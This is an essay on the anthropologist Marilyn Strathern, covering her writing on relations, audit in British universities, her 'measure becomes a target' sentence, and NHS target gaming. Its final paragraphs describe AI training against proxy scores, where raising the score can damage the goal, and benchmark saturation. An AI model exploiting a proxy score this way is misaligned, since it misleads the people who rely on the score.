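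Corsín Jiménez describes the working party's report as guidance on how to promote altruism in organ donation, and says it also considered financial incentives and benefits in kind under certain circumstances. The contrast between gifts and commodities, which had organised *The Gender of the Gift*, would have been a poor guide to policy, which has to deal with particular donors and kinds of donation. A donor who receives some benefit may still want to help.

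### The relation

Strathern gave her inaugural lecture at Cambridge in October 1994 on the relation itself. She said the subject had seemed the obvious choice, but halfway through August, the month she had set aside for writing, she was in despair, with nothing to say. She may have been thinking of an earlier failure. In her final undergraduate examinations she had chosen a question on the importance of relations in social life, thinking it was made for her, and then floundered because the only answer she could find was "Yes". She had been taught that everything was about relations. Anthropologists started from social relations, studied how some affected others, and presented the relations they discovered as their findings. She later saw that this was close to a tautology, and became interested in it for that reason.

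In the lecture she used an example from the philosopher John Locke. Londoners of the seventeenth century could see live cassowaries, large flightless birds from South-East Asia. Locke pointed out that a person could understand that one bird was the parent of another with only a hazy idea of what a cassowary was. Strathern already knew cassowaries from Papua New Guinea, and the example suited her because it put the relation ahead of the things related. It also brought together two senses of the English word "relation", a relative and a logical connection between ideas. Anthropologists rely on both, since they learn about people's relatives and then look for connections in what they have learned.

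*Relations* (2020) follows this double meaning through English and European thought. Strathern had come to think the word was less neutral than it looked. English speakers tend to hear a connection as good in itself, so a writer has to spell out that an attachment is harmful or that a judge's detachment is a virtue. Yet quarrels and separations are relations too. This is a useful warning to anthropologists who write in English and take pride in finding connections everywhere. Still, in 2018 Strathern told Corsín Jiménez that this bias towards connection might be politically useful against the "rotten political language of self-interest".

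### The complaint about her prose

Copeman and Street report that senior anthropologists of Strathern's own generation privately admit that they find her best-known books incomprehensible or have never read them. Lecturers rarely assign her work to first- or second-year students. Some colleagues also worry that her admirers, many of them with Cambridge connections, talk mainly to one another. Green, who admires her, says she repeatedly thought she had grasped the point, only to find several more. Readers cannot judge whether a book is wrong if they don't know what it claims.

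Her defenders reply that easier prose would bring back the ideas she is trying to remove. Lebner argues that words such as "society" and "individual" carry a theory, so Strathern has to change the terms before she can describe anything differently. Copeman and Street call this "slow anthropology", in which she keeps narrowing what each word can cover. Holbraad and Pedersen, in *Planet M*, see the key as her use of scale to connect and disconnect materials from different places. These are good reasons for an unfamiliar vocabulary, but they do not show that all the difficulty is necessary. Green's Venn diagram, which explains merographic thinking in a few lines, suggests that some of it is not.

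Strathern has been less protective of her style than her defenders have. Stephen Tyler and George Marcus wrote in 1987 that she was not in control of her own hesitations. In her 2018 interview with Corsín Jiménez, she called this a wonderful criticism and said she had no choice. Some of the difficulty is deliberate. She uses important terms before she discusses them, so that readers will already have met them, and she interrupts one argument to begin another that the first will need. A more serious problem, which she described to Ruckenstein and Eräsaari, comes from her taste for irony. She often writes in someone else's voice and fails to mark where it stops, so that "nobody can tell". A critic may then attack a view she was only trying out, and a defender can always say the critic has misread her.

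While working out the Hagen divorce rates, Strathern found that it was fatal not to record every decision about what counted as a marriage, and she noted that other people might need those records to check her figures. Her interpretive books contain no comparable record. She told Corsín Jiménez that she tried to do the best she could in writing them, but that "'Best' has no measure".

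## Audit in British universities and the sentence about measures and targets

### Grading departments

Strathern had just become head of department at Manchester when the first national grading of university research took place in 1986. The University Grants Committee, which distributed public money to universities, wanted to show the Thatcher government that the money was paying for worthwhile work. The exercise ran again in 1989, 1992, 1996, 2001 and 2008, and from 1992 it was called the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE). It divided research into about 70 subject categories, each with its own panel of academics. From 1989 a department submitted two publications for each member of staff it entered, along with information about its research students, outside income and plans. The panel's grade affected the university's funding, and more money came to depend on it over successive rounds.

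Teaching was assessed separately, under a procedure called Teaching Quality Assessment. Assessors went through universities department by department, reaching anthropology in 1995. They looked at how a department organised its teaching and examining rather than how much its students knew. Mills, in *The University in scaffolding*, quotes one estimate that the procedure cost universities £100 million. A new Quality Assurance Agency took over in 1997, and only four of the 665 departments assessed between 1998 and 2000 failed. In 2001 the Russell Group of elite universities led a rebellion against the agency, and a year later ministers agreed that universities should be mainly responsible for checking their own teaching.

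### "Improving ratings"

Strathern gave a lecture on these procedures at Girton College on 11 March 1997, the year before she became its Mistress, and adapted it into the paper *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). The paper begins with Emily Davies, Girton's founder, who wanted women to sit the same Cambridge examinations as men because these measured merit impartially. A good result would count even with people who doubted that women could do the work.

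Examinations of this kind were then about a century old. Cambridge had begun to rate its students by written and oral tests in the mid-1700s, and in 1792 someone proposed giving every answer a numerical mark so that examiners could rank the candidates. The blog essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, from Unintended Consequences, quotes Strathern on what followed. Once people could measure performance, they could also set targets for it, which she called "a new morality of attainment". A mark now recorded what one student had done and set a level that others ought to reach.

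Strathern saw audit as the same examination with the university as the candidate. Teaching assessors rated what a department provided for its students. RAE panels judged finished research, but they also gave credit for a good "research culture", on the theory that it produces good research. She compared this to giving candidates marks for bringing their pencils into the exam, or penalising them because the room was stuffy. A department can earn such marks by tidying up its procedures, without teaching or discovering anything more.

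Her main charge was that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". She put it more bluntly in a letter printed on 28 March 1997, less than three weeks after the lecture. Several academics had written to *The Times Higher Education Supplement* proposing "useful indicators" to help the public follow the progress of teaching and research. In *Missing the target*, Strathern (1997) called their remarks "naive in the extreme". She wrote that universities would pour resources into performing well on the indicators, and that this work would be neither teaching nor research. She could not see how better information about management targets would improve decisions about either.

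In the paper, Strathern held universities partly responsible for audit, unlike most of its critics. Universities had invented the graded examination long before governments applied it to them, and their staff still spent much of the year marking. "Auditors are not aliens", she wrote; "they are a version of ourselves". As a remedy, she suggested reducing the flow of information so that tacit knowledge, which people pick up without spelling it out, could grow.

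Mills, an anthropologist then working on university teaching, doubted that this was still possible. Students had long learned social anthropology as a craft, through informal apprenticeship, which suits a small discipline better than a mass system of higher education. He thought the useful questions were how much to make explicit, in what language and for whom. Davies's campaign, Strathern's opening example, is also one of the best arguments against her remedy. Tacit standards serve people who are already inside an institution, and Davies wanted a public examination because women were outside it.

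### Goodhart, Hoskin, Strathern

The famous sentence is in the part of the paper about examinations. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, gives the page as 308. The sentence had two predecessors.

Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England, remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that prices rise whenever one kind of bank deposit grows, and restricts those deposits. Banks can invent another kind of asset that the restriction does not cover, and their customers go on spending. The amount held in the original deposits then gives little warning of inflation. *goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay on what the law meant, points out that Goodhart was making a technical point about such relationships. Given his job at the Bank, he is unlikely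 to have opposed targets in general.

Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting and examinations, applied the idea well beyond banking in a 1996 chapter on accountability, writing that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Almost immediately afterwards she explained that Hoskin calls this Goodhart's law, and why. She never presented the idea as her own. The Cambridge mathematician McIntyre (2000) credits them accurately on a web page about the law, writing that Strathern restated it "following Hoskin". Many later writers have left out Hoskin, and often Strathern too, and attributed her words to Goodhart.

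Her wording is easier to remember than Hoskin's and slightly weaker. A measure can stop being good without becoming bad in the sense of misleading anyone. It may only stop being informative, as happens in her example.

### What a 2.1 tells an employer

Strathern, who had come top of the 2.1s in her own year, wrote that the more people expect a 2.1, the less it distinguishes one student's performance from another's. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose an employer has 100 applicants who are typical of their year's graduates, and will consider only those with at least a 2.1. The last column gives the average information, in bits, that the employer gets from learning whether an applicant meets that requirement. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If *p* is the share of graduates with at least a 2.1, the average information is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1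 − *p*).

| Graduates with at least a 2.1 (invented) | Applicants ruled out | Information per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 0.97 bits |
| 80% | 20 | 0.72 bits |
| 95% | 5 | 0.29 bits |

An employer who requires a 2.1 rules out 60 of 100 applicants if 40 per cent of them have one, but only five if 95 per cent do. Those five stand out more than they would have before.

The calculation is the same whatever made the share rise. Students may have worked harder, lecturers may have taught better, or examiners may have become more generous. In the first two cases a 2.1 still indicates the same knowledge as before, so no regularity of Goodhart's kind has collapsed, yet the employer is no better able to choose. This can happen without gaming, which means raising the recorded result without the improvement it is supposed to show, as when a department rewrites its paperwork for the assessors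 but does not change its teaching. People use Strathern's sentence for all these situations, which need different remedies. A finer scale of marks would help the employer choose among good graduates, but would not stop a department from improving only its paperwork.

In this way, teaching assessment itself lost its ability to distinguish between departments. Only four of 665 failed, so learning whether a department had passed gave a prospective student about 0.05 bits of information. The pass mark could not help anyone choose a university, although fear of failing may have led some departments to improve their teaching.

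Something similar may have happened with "impact", the effect of research outside universities, which the RAE's successor, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), began to grade. Strathern (2017), *Comment on Fochler and de Rijcke’s “Implicated in the indicator game?”*, described universities "scrambling over themselves" to help their researchers demonstrate it. As an anecdote, she added that she had heard the research council for the social sciences was overwhelmed by the high quality of the impact reports it received, and she wondered whether the quality was uniform. Her more substantial objection was to the definition of impact, which had to fall on someone outside the research, so work that improved teaching or helped colleagues in the same discipline did not count.

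### Commentary on compliance

Strathern also helped to run the system she criticised. As a head of department she had to persuade her colleagues to comply with the RAE. She chaired its anthropology panel for one exercise and sat on it for another. She told Ruckenstein and Eräsaari in 2009 that she had contributed "because I cannot see any other system".

She dealt with this position through irony, which she called "a commentary on compliance". Her staff could see what was wrong with the exercise, and she would reflect their feelings back to them while the department got on with its submission. The irony was partly at her own expense, since she was doing the thing she mocked. She found this therapeutic, but also thought it betrayed the politics of her parents, for whom, in the 1930s, people showed what they thought by taking action.

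Irony let her be honest with colleagues without costing the department money, as open refusal might have done, but it gave the people who designed the exercise no reason to change it. In her 2017 comment she identified a related weakness among academics in the early years of audit. They were too ready to see things from the position of beleaguered ministers and overworked administrators, a scholarly virtue that "cede[d] too much to other interests". They also found it hard to argue against words such as "excellence" and "accountability". By 2017 she thought academics had learned to respond with more maturity, and she admired a research group that had tried to change the system, adapt to it and ignore it at the same time.

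Strathern also objected to some measures for reasons unrelated to their use as targets. She told Ruckenstein and Eräsaari that questionnaires at the end of a lecture course are useful for capturing students' immediate reactions but cannot show what they will have learned in the long run, because learning takes time.

*Audit Cultures*, the collection she edited in 2000, examined audit in other institutions. Richard Harper accompanied International Monetary Fund officials on a mission to a member country and described how they and local officials used negotiations and formal meetings to turn economic data into an agreed picture. Eleanor Rimoldi compared university courses in New Zealand with training in beauty therapy, where quality checks had also broken a continuous skill into separate "units of learning". Maryon McDonald studied the European Commission, whose staff brought different national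 ideas of good administration to their work. Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that reviewed the book, valued these cases more than the complaints about academic life because they showed that audit depends on particular people and relationships, even though it appears neutral.

The reviewer also liked Strathern's suggestion that audit is an "actant", the French sociologist Bruno Latour's word for anything, human or not, that affects what happens. Strathern later explained that this was partly a quip. The anthropologist Michael Herzfeld had asked scholars to look for the social agents behind institutions, and she offered him a non-human one. Taken literally, the idea would excuse from responsibility the ministers, vice-chancellors and panel members who decide what to measure, a group that had included Strathern.

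### The case for accountability

Strathern took the phrase "audit explosion" from Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, criticised Power for declining to define audit, which allowed almost any check to count as further evidence of its spread, and for passing quickly over its history. The English Exchequer was auditing accounts in the twelfth century, and in the nineteenth, small shareholders in Oldham cotton mills appointed auditors from among themselves and relied on the accounts those auditors checked. A study of public management in eight countries found that the role of audit had, if anything, declined. Maltby concluded that the protests of academics, doctors and civil servants were "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable".

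The historical criticism applies less to Strathern, because she traced audit to eighteenth-century examinations and did not claim that universities had once relied on trust alone. A finding about eight countries is also weak evidence about British universities, where the new procedures were plain to see. But she too used "audit" very broadly, and her objections to rating a department's research culture need not apply to checking its accounts. Maltby's last point is harder to answer. The public pays for universities and has an interest in knowing what they do, and academics' tacit knowledge does not give the public that information.

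It is uncertain whether the RAE improved British research. It covered the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of ungraded British universities to compare. According to Times Higher Education, many people credit the early exercises with raising British research performance, but many other countries run their universities effectively without anything comparable. The official estimate of the REF's cost in 2014 was £250 million.

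The National Health Service provides a better test. In the early 2000s England and Wales both expected ambulances to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and Scotland later adopted the same target. Only England included it in published "star ratings", which could shame a failing ambulance trust and lead to its chief executive's dismissal. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) found that three English trusts met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 did so four years later. Wales missed the target and set easier ones, and in 2005–06 the Welsh and Scottish services were both still below 60 per cent.

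Some of the improvement in England was false. In about a third of trusts, staff had "corrected" response times, and one trust's graph of them spiked sharply at exactly eight minutes. The NHS inspectorate estimated that even the worst of these corrections added at most 6 per cent to a trust's performance, while improvements since 1999 had reached 20 per cent. Trusts also had considerable freedom to decide which calls counted as most urgent, and the proportion varied fivefold between them. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and the proportion reached within eight minutes hardly improved.

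So the recorded times became less reliable, while ambulances did arrive sooner. Strathern's sentence describes the loss of reliability but does not settle whether a target is worth having. Bevan and Hamblin think some gaming is unavoidable, because nobody takes a measure seriously unless something depends on it. They recommend checking the measure against another, such as how often crews restart a patient's heart. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in Unintended Consequences, gives a reason why targets can sometimes work. Laws that make food workers wash their hands have not broken the link between washing and less disease, because washing prevents disease. Patients likewise benefit from a faster arrival but not from a faster recorded time.

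The evidence on hospital waiting is less clear. Emergency departments in England had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the target cut the time affected patients spent there by 21 minutes and their mortality by 14 per cent, though doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a review that found no consistent improvement in clinical outcomes. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until they were sure of seeing them within four hours of arrival. *Space, place and (waiting) time* reports that hospitals met targets for planned treatment by taking the people who had waited longest ahead of others with more urgent needs.

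These results count against any general claim that targets do more harm than good. They are less useful for judging the RAE, because an ambulance's arrival can be timed, but there is no comparable check on whether a department has a good research culture.

### Audit culture since the RAE

Cris Shore and Susan Wright, anthropologists whose work Strathern had cited in 1997, extended the argument to companies, governments and private life in *Audit Culture* (2024). Strathern endorsed it for the publisher as "a visionary book". In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), they compare academics to goldfish trying to make out the bowl they swim in. They trace rankings and performance indicators to a neoliberal form of government. This gives the state more of the responsibility than Strathern's account did, which started from Cambridge examiners.

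The habits she described have also outlasted the RAE. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), published by the higher education think tank HEPI, describes academics who choose research topics to suit journals, manage their lists of publications and bargain over promotion criteria, and managers who try to improve the university's figures. Some of the academics are only protecting themselves, which fits Strathern's experience of complying with a system she disliked.

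Artificial intelligence researchers have taken up Goodhart's law because they often train a system to raise a score that stands in for what they want. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can fail. The highest scores may be partly due to luck. A score that tracked the goal in ordinary cases may stop doing so in extreme ones. Raising the score may itself damage the goal, and someone with other aims may exploit the score. ModelThinkers, a website about reasoning, describes the paper as meant to inform AI development. The title credits Goodhart, and the four failures are closer to his collapsing regularity than to Strathern's example of the 2.1.

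Her example fits a different problem, one that affects benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. When nearly every new model gets nearly every question right, researchers can no longer use the test to tell which is better, even if there was no cheating and every model has improved. They then need a harder test, just as an employer with 95 applicants with 2.1s might start asking for a first.
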